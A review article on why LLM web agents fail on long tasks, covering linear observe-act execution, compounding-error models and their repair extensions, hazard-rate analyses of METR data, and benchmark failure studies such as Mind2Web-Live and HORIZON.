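# Error accumulation, repetitive loops and missing backtracking in LLM web agents

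## How does a web agent work through a task, and what makes its execution linear?

A web agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to operate websites for a user. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as finding a flight or ordering a printer cartridge, and the program clicks, types and scrolls until it finishes the job or reaches its step limit. Most web agents work in a single sequence, in which they look at the page, pick one action, carry it out and look again.

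Three problems recur when web agents work on tasks of more than a few steps: small errors add up, the agent repeats itself on the same page, or it enters a dead end and stays there. Linear execution can cause these problems, but so can a weak model, a poor view of the page or a lost record of earlier steps, so we need to define linear execution precisely.

### The cycle of observing, reasoning and acting

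The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave Google's model PaLM-540B a few worked examples that cycled through a written thought, an action and the resulting observation. The model then continued in the same format. In the simplest setting it had three actions: search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it joins the text that the model reads before its next action, and it can contain a plan, a note on progress or a reason to try something else. On question answering and fact checking, the model did slightly better when it acted with thoughts than without them. Yao and colleagues already reported a frequent error in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

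Web agents kept this pattern, which *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes as four repeated operations: observe the page; call the model with the goal, the history and the observation; execute the action the model returns; and append the observation and action to the history. One round is a step. The model chooses the action, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. In the *WebFovea* (2026) agent, for instance, the model never controls the browser directly. The harness executes the chosen action on the page and reports the page's response to the model.

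The model usually receives the page as a screenshot, HTML code, or an accessibility tree, a simplified structure that browsers maintain for screen readers and that lists each button, link and field with its role and label. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that makes such an agent, gives the example of a single text field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of accessibility tree. However, the tree lacks labels that the site's developers never wrote, and it may not show which of two overlapping windows is on top. A screenshot does show the layering, but models often miss a calendar cell 24 pixels wide. Vardanyan's agent uses both the tree and screenshots. In *WebVoyager* (He, Yao et al., 2024), the agent's harness draws a numbered box around most clickable elements, and the model chooses one by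 giving its number. Any of these views can be wrong or incomplete, and an agent that misreads the page will make mistakes whatever its control structure.

Web agents choose from a short list of actions. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent click, hover, type, press key combinations and scroll; open, switch and close tabs; go to an address, back or forward; and stop with an answer. Its prompt tells the model to issue one action at a time. *WebVoyager* adds waiting and a jump to a search engine, which He and colleagues included because agents often get stuck on one site. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works at a lower level, with mouse movements and keystrokes over a whole desktop.

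Harnesses differ most in how much of the agent's history they give the model. The first WebArena agents received only their previous action. WebVoyager keeps every thought and action but only the three latest observations. *WebFovea* keeps the full text of thoughts and actions, the five latest screenshots and, where relevant, a one-sentence note on what the last action did. An agent that opened the right product page nine steps ago may therefore still have a record of the click but no longer be able to see what was on the page.

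*Skim* (2026) lists three ways a run can end: the agent decides that the task is complete, decides that it is impossible, or exhausts its budget of steps. The budget was 30 steps in the first WebArena experiments and 15 in those of WebVoyager and OSWorld. In WebArena, Zhou and colleagues also halted a run after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeated one action more than three times on the same observation. When they prompted GPT-4 to stop on impossible tasks, it mistakenly declared 54.9% of the feasible ones impossible.

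Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, supply a compact notation for all this. Let $g$ be the goal, $o_0$ the first observation, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the reasoning, the action and the resulting observation at step $i$. The trajectory after $t$ steps is

$$\tau_{\le t} = \big(o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t)\big)$$

and the agent draws its next action from a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over actions given the goal and the trajectory so far:

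$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

Because the agent samples its action, the same goal and trajectory can lead to different actions on different runs. The formula uses the whole trajectory, but in practice the policy receives only the history, which is the part of the trajectory that the harness still passes on. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) makes this explicit by adding a memory that the agent updates at every step and reasons from. Either way, the input to the agent's next choice includes its past mistakes but not the actions it could have taken instead, unless a thought mentions them.

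### What makes execution linear

Execution is linear when the agent commits to one action per step, stores no alternatives, and has no earlier state that it can restore.

A web agent commits to one action at a time, executing it and observing the result before selecting the next. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that the later course of the run stays unspecified until those observations arrive, whether the agent uses screenshots, page structures or programmatic interfaces. Some harnesses allow several actions per step. The agent of *WebChallenger* (2026) can chain up to five on the same page, with a light update of the page between them, but it still follows one path.

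Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, emphasise that a step-by-step agent stores no alternatives. On their account, it implicitly weighs several candidate actions, picks one and discards the others. They liken this to breadth-first search, which examines every option at one depth before going deeper. The comparison seems strained, because breadth-first search keeps a queue of states it has yet to explore, which a step-by-step agent lacks.

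Many agents run in environments that can be restored to an earlier state, but the agents can't restore them themselves. OSWorld runs in virtual machines that can return to a saved snapshot, and Zhou and colleagues can reset a WebArena site to its initial state in a few seconds to a minute. Both benchmarks use this to prepare tasks, and neither offers it to the agent as an action. On a live shopping site, even the agent's operator usually can't restore an earlier state. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) argue in *WebOperator* that without explicit backtracking, undoing a single misstep can require complex and brittle navigation.

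A linear agent can still recover from mistakes, but it has no built-in support for doing so and must improvise with ordinary actions, such as pressing Back, clearing a form, starting a new search or writing a thought that abandons its plan. Duan and colleagues describe a run in which the agent, looking for a flight on Delta's website, clicked the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and had reopened Delta by step 8. The model worked this out from the history, without a recovery mechanism in the harness, and moved forward to a usable page. Pressing Back does not always undo a mistake. WebArena defines it as visiting the last address, which may not restore a half-completed form and will not cancel an order.

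Other web agents plan the full sequence of actions before they begin, and must replan or fail when a page doesn't match the plan. Tree-search agents keep the states they have explored, score them and continue from the most promising one.

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) makes the most general criticism of linear execution, using terms from scheduling. In an agent loop, at most one operation is ready to run at any moment, and an opaque LLM call decides which one it is. Of the 70 open-source agent projects Wei surveyed, 42 use such a loop. Wei objects that the dependencies between steps exist only in the text the model reads, that nothing limits the number of retries after a failure, and that the model can silently overwrite its plan. In an illustrative programming task, the agent starts with no alternative patch and no rule for when to switch to one. It writes one patch,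 the tests fail, it decides on the spot to write a different patch, and the tests pass.

The loop in this illustration does complete the task, so the example also counts in its favor. Wei's alternative is a fixed graph of operations that recovers from failure by retrying, then attempting a local repair, then making a new plan, but this design has not been implemented or tested. The survey also complicates the view that linear execution causes repetition. Wei commonly saw failure loops among systems that orchestrate their work as graphs, and rarely among those built as state machines, which prescribe the permitted transitions. This observation is qualitative and concerns general-purpose agents, but it suggests that explicit limits on what may follow a failure matter regardless of how many paths a system can hold.

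### A kettle by Friday

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an electric kettle for under $40, with delivery by Friday. The shop has one that qualifies, which costs $34 and would arrive on Thursday. At step 1, the agent searches for "electric kettle". At step 2, it sets the maximum price. At step 3, it tries to tick "Delivery by Friday" but ticks the box above it, "Pickup by Friday". The $34 kettle disappears from the list because the local store does not stock it. Five others remain, all under $40, but the shop cannot deliver any of them before the following Tuesday.

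The example is invented, but this kind of mistake is common. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that wrong or missing filters and sorting options accounted for 57.7% of the failures of Operator, OpenAI's web agent of early 2025.

The run can now go wrong in several ways. The agent may take the ticked box as proof of the delivery date, open the cheapest kettle, put it in the basket and pay. Each step after the third makes sense given the page the agent sees, but the task still fails. A purchase like this takes perhaps a dozen steps, and the quantity, address and delivery option each give the agent another opportunity to make a mistake it doesn't repair. Error accumulation is the fall in the chance of success as these opportunities increase.

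The agent might instead check the dates. It opens the first kettle's page, reads "Tuesday", goes back, and does the same for the other four. Then it opens the first page again. It is now in a loop and gets no new information.

Even without the repetition, the filtered list is a dead end for an agent that intends to choose from it, because it shows five wrong kettles and leaves out the sixth. The agent can repair the error from the current page by unticking the pickup box and ticking the right one. It can also replan and try another shop, or backtrack to the results after step 2 and choose a different filter, although on some sites the Back button will reload the list with the wrong box still ticked. Once the agent has paid, it can't undo the purchase through navigation alone.

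Linear execution explains only part of this. The agent may tick the wrong box because the two boxes sit close together in its view of the page, or because the model confuses pickup with delivery. It may visit the first kettle again because its history no longer contains that page. Because execution is linear, the harness keeps neither the other box as an untried option nor a copy of the unfiltered list after step 3. The agent can still recover if the model checks the filters.

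### The tests and their judges

Five benchmarks recur in measurements of web agents: WebArena, WebVoyager, OSWorld, Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live. The first three, cited earlier for their agent designs, are also sets of tasks. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mind2Web-Live, which is built around "key nodes", points that every valid route to the goal must pass, such as a particular web address or filter value.

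| Benchmark | Built by | Tasks | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Zhou and colleagues | 812, on self-hosted versions of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and similar | Programs that check the answer or the site's state; GPT-4 for free-form answers |
| WebVoyager | He and colleagues | 643, on 15 live sites | Humans, or GPT-4V from the answer and screenshots |
| Mind2Web-Live | Pan and colleagues | 542, on live sites; 104 of them form the test set | Mostly rules at the key nodes |
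| Online-Mind2Web | Xue and colleagues | 300, on 136 live sites | Humans, or an LLM judge, WebJudge |
| OSWorld | Xie and colleagues | 369, on desktop and web applications in virtual machines | A script for each task |

WebVoyager is an easier test than Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues wrote a trivial agent that searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A high score on WebVoyager is therefore weak evidence that an agent can complete a long sequence of filters and forms.

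Both rule-based and language-model judges make errors. Rules are repeatable but can reject work that a person would accept. In one comparison that Xue and colleagues reproduce, humans passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7's WebArena runs, while the official rules passed 30.8%. Language models are more flexible, but their agreement with humans varies. WebJudge agreed with human verdicts about 85% of the time. WebVoyager's automatic judge agreed 85.3% of the time when He and colleagues tested it on their own tasks, but only 74% to 79% of the time on Online-Mind2Web. Its agreement also fell markedly as runs grew longer, so its verdicts are weaker evidence about long tasks. WebJudge first selects the screenshots relevant to the task, and its agreement held up relatively well even at 80 steps.

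## How do small errors add up over a long task?

The simplest model of error accumulation treats a web task as a chain of $N$ steps that must all go right. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, it gets through two steps with probability $p \times p$ and through the whole task with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^N$$

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to that rate:

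$$N_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$, this is $0.693 / 0.01005$, or 69 steps. At 97% accuracy per step, an agent would complete a 12-step task like the kettle purchase 69% of the time and a 30-step task 40% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 12 steps | Success over 30 steps | Steps until success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 4% | 7 |
| 95% | 54% | 21% | 14 |
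| 97% | 69% | 40% | 23 |
| 99% | 89% | 74% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 693 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. Going from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a single-step test, but it raises the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to about 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that progress that seems to be slowing on short tests can still produce exponential growth in the length of tasks that models complete.

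### The assumptions and their history

The formula requires that accuracy be constant and independent from step to step and that the agent never correct itself, so that a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and trace them to the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

LeCun made the argument in 2023 about text, not web tasks. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. The formula appears in *Objective-Driven AI*, notes on a talk he gave in July 2023. In posts collected on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce $e$ but thought it could not remove the problem as long as models generate text one token at a time. He was still calling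 such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) agrees that the algebra is sound but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable, especially where a checker guides the model. Web agents give some reason to doubt that they are, because the page responds to each action. An agent shopping for a kettle that ticks the wrong delivery box sees a different list of products, and may notice the mistake.

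Concern about compounding errors predates LLMs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn to copy an expert's choices from examples. Such a program's choices affect which situations it meets next, so it can face situations unlike those in its training examples. The paper showed that errors therefore compound, with a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

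*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, it makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it is completely lost from then on, it forfeits the remaining $H-t+1$ steps of a task of length $H$. The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\lesssim\; \min(H,\ \epsilon H^2)$$

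If a learner has a 3% chance of error at each step and never recovers from its first error, it loses an average of 10.6 steps in a 30-step task. With the same error rate, a learner that recovered immediately after every error would lose only 0.9, so the difference is entirely due to recovery.

The formula $p^N$ also makes the strong assumption that accuracy is constant. Suppose an agent averages 97% per step because it gets 99% of steps right on half of all websites and 95% on the other half. Over 30 steps it succeeds 74% of the time on the easy sites and 21% on the hard ones, which averages to 48%, not the 40% the formula predicts. Using the average accuracy in $p^N$ is therefore too pessimistic when accuracy differs between sites. A decline in accuracy within a run has the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues observed such a decline on a simple adding task, partly because of self-conditioning,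 the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones.

### What repair changes

A linear agent can still repair mistakes with ordinary actions, and a small extension of the model shows how much this could matter. Let $q$ be the chance that an agent on track makes an error at the next step, and let $r$ be the chance that an agent off track gets back on track at the next step. If $c_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

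$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,(1-c_t)$$

The agent is on track at the start, so $c_0 = 1$ and the solution is

$$c_N = \frac{r}{q+r} + \frac{q}{q+r}\,(1-q-r)^N$$

Without repair, $r = 0$ and the formula reduces to the original model, $(1-q)^N$. With any repair, the second term shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer, and the probability settles at $r/(q+r)$. If the error chance is 0.03 per step, the probability that the agent is on track after 30 steps is about 40% for $r = 0$, 77% for $r = 0.1$ and 94% for $r = 0.5$. These rates are illustrations, not measurements of any agent, but they show that two agents with the same error chance per step can differ widely in how likely they are to be on track late in a long task.

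The calculation is too optimistic in some ways. An agent can be on track at step 30 without having finished the task, because repairs use up steps. When $r = 0.1$, an error takes ten steps to repair on average, which is a third of WebArena's original step budget and two thirds of WebVoyager's. The calculation also uses the same chance of repair at every step, but an agent that never compares the delivery date with the user's request may have no realistic chance of noticing the wrong box, however many steps it has left.

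Some errors cannot be repaired. Suppose that one error in ten is irreversible, such as paying for the wrong item or messaging the wrong person, and that the other nine can be repaired. The table shows the chance of being on track under both versions, again with a 0.03 chance of error per step.

| Chance of repair per step | 30 steps, all errors repairable | 30 steps, one in ten irreversible | 100 steps, all errors repairable | 100 steps, one in ten irreversible |
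|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 87% | 94% | 71% |

Irreversible errors make the chance of success decline exponentially again, but more slowly. For an agent with a repair chance of 0.5, it now falls to one half after about 225 steps, compared with 23 for an agent that repairs nothing. Ordinary slips slow the agent down, but the long-run decline comes from the 0.3% of steps on which it does something it can't undo. On very long tasks, preventing those few errors therefore helps more than improving repair further.

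*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$ per step. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$ and fails for good with probability $b$. In this model, an error is reversible at first but can become irreversible if the agent doesn't correct it. This fits the kettle example well, since having the wrong kettle in the basket does no harm until the agent pays.

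After an error, the agent recovers before failing permanently with probability $r/(r+b)$, where $r$ is the recovery rate per step and $b$ is the rate of permanent failure. With $b = 0.05$, an agent repairs half of its errors in time if $r = 0.05$, and five in six if $r = 0.25$. Wang, Wen and colleagues set the error rate per step at $q = 0.03$ and calculate that raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of avoiding permanent failure over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. They chose these rates for illustration. They could not have estimated them from the empirical part of their study, which covers 95 failed runs and no successful ones, so it can't show how often recovery saves a run.

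They also write down a general form that covers all these cases. Let $\lambda_t$ be the hazard, the chance that a run fails for good at step $t$ given that it has not failed before. The probability of surviving $N$ steps is then

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

The $p^N$ model assumes a constant hazard of $1-p$. In practice, the hazard could rise or fall during a run as the agent repairs errors, becomes familiar with a site or accumulates mistakes in its history. Researchers have tried to find out whether it rises or falls using data on success at different task lengths.

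### Does an agent have a half-life?

The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, with others in cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measures a task's length by the time a human takes to complete it, not by the number of steps the agent takes. The results therefore apply to web agents only by analogy, but the statistical problem is the same.

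*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) argues that a constant hazard rate explains METR's results fairly well. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute the task would take a human, its success rate declines exponentially with task length. Its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

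This is the $p^N$ model with human minutes in place of steps. It predicts that an agent should reach 80% success on tasks about $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times as long as those on which it reaches 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated task lengths of 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this within the margin of error. He judged that the exponential curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has two, but he did not compare them formally. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

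People did better than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph might combine results from people of different abilities.

In February 2026 he changed his mind about the agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's analysis that had replaced the exponential curve with a Weibull curve:

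$$S(t) = e^{-(t/a)^k}$$

Here $a$ sets the timescale and $k$ controls how the hazard changes with task length. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the data, to have a value closer to the human one, and was puzzled that it did not.

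The value of $k$ makes a large difference on tasks much longer or shorter than those an agent completes half the time. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant hazard gives it a 0.4% success rate on eight-hour tasks, whereas $k = 0.6$ gives it 9%. A value of 0.37 gives 22%, in line with people's success rate on tasks eight times as long as those they completed half the time. On short tasks, a lower $k$ instead means a lower success rate. The same agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds with a constant hazard, but only up to about three seconds with $k = 0.6$. Ord cautioned that forecasts at 99% reliability are very uncertain, because METR's original curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a task length about twenty times greater at that level.

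### Why the success curve does not settle it

Tasks differ in difficulty, and a mixture of tasks with constant hazards looks like a single task with a declining hazard, as Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper. A declining hazard therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent that gets through the start of a task has probably understood it and become less likely to fail later.

The agent with easy and hard websites shows why. Its average risk of error is 3% at the first step. After 30 steps without repair, most runs on hard sites have failed and most runs on easy sites have not. The surviving runs are therefore mainly on easy sites, and their average risk at the next step is 1.9%, falling to 1.1% after 100 steps. The risk appears to have fallen by almost two thirds, although it has not changed on any site.

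Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned this point into a proof. METR fits the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and $\beta$ sets the steepness. Whenever $\beta$ is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve. The Weibull curve has the same weakness. In Zhao's model, a value of 0.6 across all tasks is compatible with any value of 0.6 or more within each task, including values above 1, for which the risk rises. More data of the same kind would not help, because the different explanations predict the same curve.

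Repeated runs of the same task can help. Suppose that each task has its own difficulty $Z$ and that the agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability $e^{-Z(t/a)^k}$. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of this probability, which doubles the exponent. Multiplying the length $t$ by $2^{1/k}$ has the same effect. Averaged over tasks, the probability $m_2(t)$ that both runs succeed is therefore

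$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

If the hazard is constant, $k = 1$, and succeeding twice at one-hour tasks is just as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, two short runs are easier than one long one, because the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first. Comparing the curve for double successes with the ordinary curve therefore estimates $k$ without distortion from differences in task difficulty.

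Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data and estimated $1/k$, which would be above 1 if the risk declined. No model had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. In the older release, all five frontier models had intervals entirely below 1 when Zhao used runs from separate batches, which suggests that the risk rose. Results from the newer release were less clear. Only five of its frontier models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those had intervals below 1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people, none of the ten frontier models had an interval below 1.

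These results assume that runs of the same task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that the ordinary success curve has the shape METR fitted. The data can't verify these assumptions. Interpreting $k$ as a description of what happens during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. Nobody can check this because METR has each task at only one length. If it is false, $k$ above 1 may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

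Zhao's argument is stronger against Ord's revision than it is for a rising hazard. The proof removes the main reason to believe that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The evidence that they become more likely to fail comes from a few models and depends on how METR obtained its human times. The hazard could also be constant within each task.

### Lengthening the same task

The natural remedy is to lengthen the same task and measure what happens. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, using a benchmark called HORIZON that includes web tasks. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. Counting the steps the agent actually takes would be misleading, because errors add steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues point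 out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a graph of success against steps taken would partly reflect the extra steps in failing runs.

For the web tests, Wang, Bai and colleagues took WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run and joined them into composite tasks. One composite task was to find what customers thought of a brush and how much the user's latest cancelled and latest pending orders had cost. Each level kept the tasks from the level below and added longer ones. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, three times at each level. Success on the web tasks collapsed when very few subtasks were combined, earlier than on operating-system and database tasks.

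If the parts were independent, an agent that reliably solves each one should usually solve two or three together. A collapse this early suggests that combining tasks adds difficulties. Some are built into the test, since a composite task requires the agent to switch between goals and keep track of several answers. The nesting also does not completely isolate the effect of length, because it adds new tasks instead of extending a single one.

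HORIZON's robot tasks allow a rough check of the $p^N$ model. An agent had to plan the movements of two simulated robot arms handling coloured cubes. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of trials at the shortest length and in 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. The agent wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not correct errors along the way and the $p^N$ model should apply. But if accuracy per action were constant, GPT-5-mini's drop from 93% to 41% would require the second level to contain almost twelve times as much work as the first. The samples are small (the percentages fit nine tasks run three times), but even a starting rate of 86% would require about six times as much work. Accuracy per action probably fell as the plans grew.

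Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute the failures on longer tasks mainly to dividing the task badly into subtasks and forgetting constraints or observations. They used an LLM to classify the failures, and its labels agreed well with a human annotator's on 40 failed runs. In one of their web runs, for example, the agent had to find the total of the user's latest cancelled order, among other things. It repeatedly left the order page for the Video Games category. At step 32 it read the correct total, $365.42, and wrote that it would report the figure after visiting Video Games. It still had not reported it when the run ended at the 60-step limit. The agent had already found the number and kept choosing to go elsewhere, so a small, constant chance of a wrong click at each step describes this run poorly.

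## Where do errors enter a run, and does one error lead to more?

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent planned badly, misread a page, chose the wrong action or failed to change course. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested planning, execution and replanning separately on the 104 tasks of the Mind2Web-Live test set. It used three small models, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received each page as text, without screenshots.

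### Sound plans, poor execution

The researchers first compared the models' plans with human plans, which they derived from the benchmark's key nodes. The human plans averaged three subgoals. GPT-5-nano left out only 4.2% of the human steps when it planned in ordinary language, and 2.2% when it used PDDL, a formal language that gives each action preconditions and effects. Its main fault was adding extra steps. Its ordinary-language plans averaged 5.5 steps, 29.4% of which matched nothing in the human plan.

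They then gave GPT-5-nano the human plans to carry out. It completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. By the $p^N$ formula, an agent that completes each of three subgoals 73% of the time would complete all three about 39% of the time. The agent did only slightly worse with its own PDDL plans than with the human ones, so planning was not its main weakness. The other two models did worse even with human plans.

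| Model | Success with human plans | Share of actions that left the page unchanged | Share of failures from repeating an action more than three times | Share of direct links that led nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 36.4% | 34.2% | 10.4% | 32.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.2% | about 25% | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 41.2% | 6.7% | 31.2% |

About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page. Some of these may have been legitimate, because one permitted action only saves information for later. A further 16.7% of its actions took place outside the website the task specified. Repeating an action more than three times accounted for only about a tenth of its failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this least but had the lowest success rate.

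These results suggest that errors come from page perception and action choice at least as much as from planning. A perfect plan would not have prevented some of the mistakes. In one run, the agent needed to filter for the Safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. In other runs, it entered a postcode and assumed the search had worked.

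The action format also mattered. When GPT-5-nano had to write out each action and its target in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list. The agent executed actions one at a time in both cases, so linear execution can't explain the difference.

Planning and execution errors can be hard to tell apart, however. One task was to find deals for the Great Escape park on the website of Six Flags, an amusement park chain. The agent's plan included selecting the park from a menu. It tried to select "Great Escape Park", failed, clicked the menu and tried again, failing three times in all. The human plan was only to go to the park's page and then its ticket store, which allowed a route that avoided the menu. This looks like an execution failure, but a less specific plan might have prevented it.

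An LLM also decided when each subgoal was complete. The researchers agreed with its subgoal verdicts in 41 of the 50 cases they checked, and with its final verdict on the task in 43 of 50. A wrong subgoal verdict could make the agent move on too early or keep working on a subgoal it had already finished, so some apparent execution errors may have been caused by wrong verdicts.

After a failed attempt, Aghzal and colleagues let the model make one new plan, either continuing from the last success or starting again. This improved GPT-5-nano's success rate substantially but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. They attribute the improvement to what the model had learned by exploring the site, though part of it may also come from the extra actions a new plan allows. The new plans resembled the human ones less than the original plans had. For PDDL plans, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2%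 to 14.5%, but this may partly reflect the instructions, which told the model to leave out steps it had already completed.

### Different tests, different weak points

Where larger models fail depends on what the harness does for them. In *WebNavigator* (2026), the harness gave an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro a map of each WebArena site and a path to the relevant page. Of the agent's failures, 58.7% came after it had reached the right page, where it gave a wrong answer, missed a constraint or misjudged whether it had finished. Only 12.4% came from failing to find the page. *GTA* (2026) examined tasks that combine information from several pages, without giving the agent such a map. In 90 of 100 failed runs, the agent never reached all the pages it needed.

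Failures on live websites often come from the site itself. *OpenWebRL* (2026) sorted 100 failed runs by cause, and the largest group involved access restrictions, CAPTCHAs and pages that did not load. Poor planning and forgotten constraints came next, for example when the agent chose a product that met the user's requirements for price and colour but not for size. Inaccurate interaction with the page accounted for 13%, and was more likely when the agent took several actions before looking at the page again.

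Sometimes the agent chooses the right action but it fails. Shahnovsky and Dror observed agents that had identified the right element but could not act on it, and one that wrote a scroll command in the wrong format. Some of these actions succeeded after one or two retries, while others kept failing until the agent reached the limit on identical attempts.

Where a run ends is weak evidence of where it went wrong. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), eight models failed 1,683 of 2,400 runs, and 52.2% of the failed runs ended at the 50-step limit. In those runs, the mistake that caused the failure could have come at any point.

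### Adding numbers with a record of mistakes

If errors were independent, a mistake at one step would not change the chance of a mistake at a later one. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that models almost never fail a single step. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. If the first two words were "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers would be 88 and 57. The model needed no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and it did not have to plan because the sequence of words determined each step.

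The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Models stayed close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

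Accuracy might fall because the history grows longer, or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the researchers raised the share of errors, which is the effect of self-conditioning.

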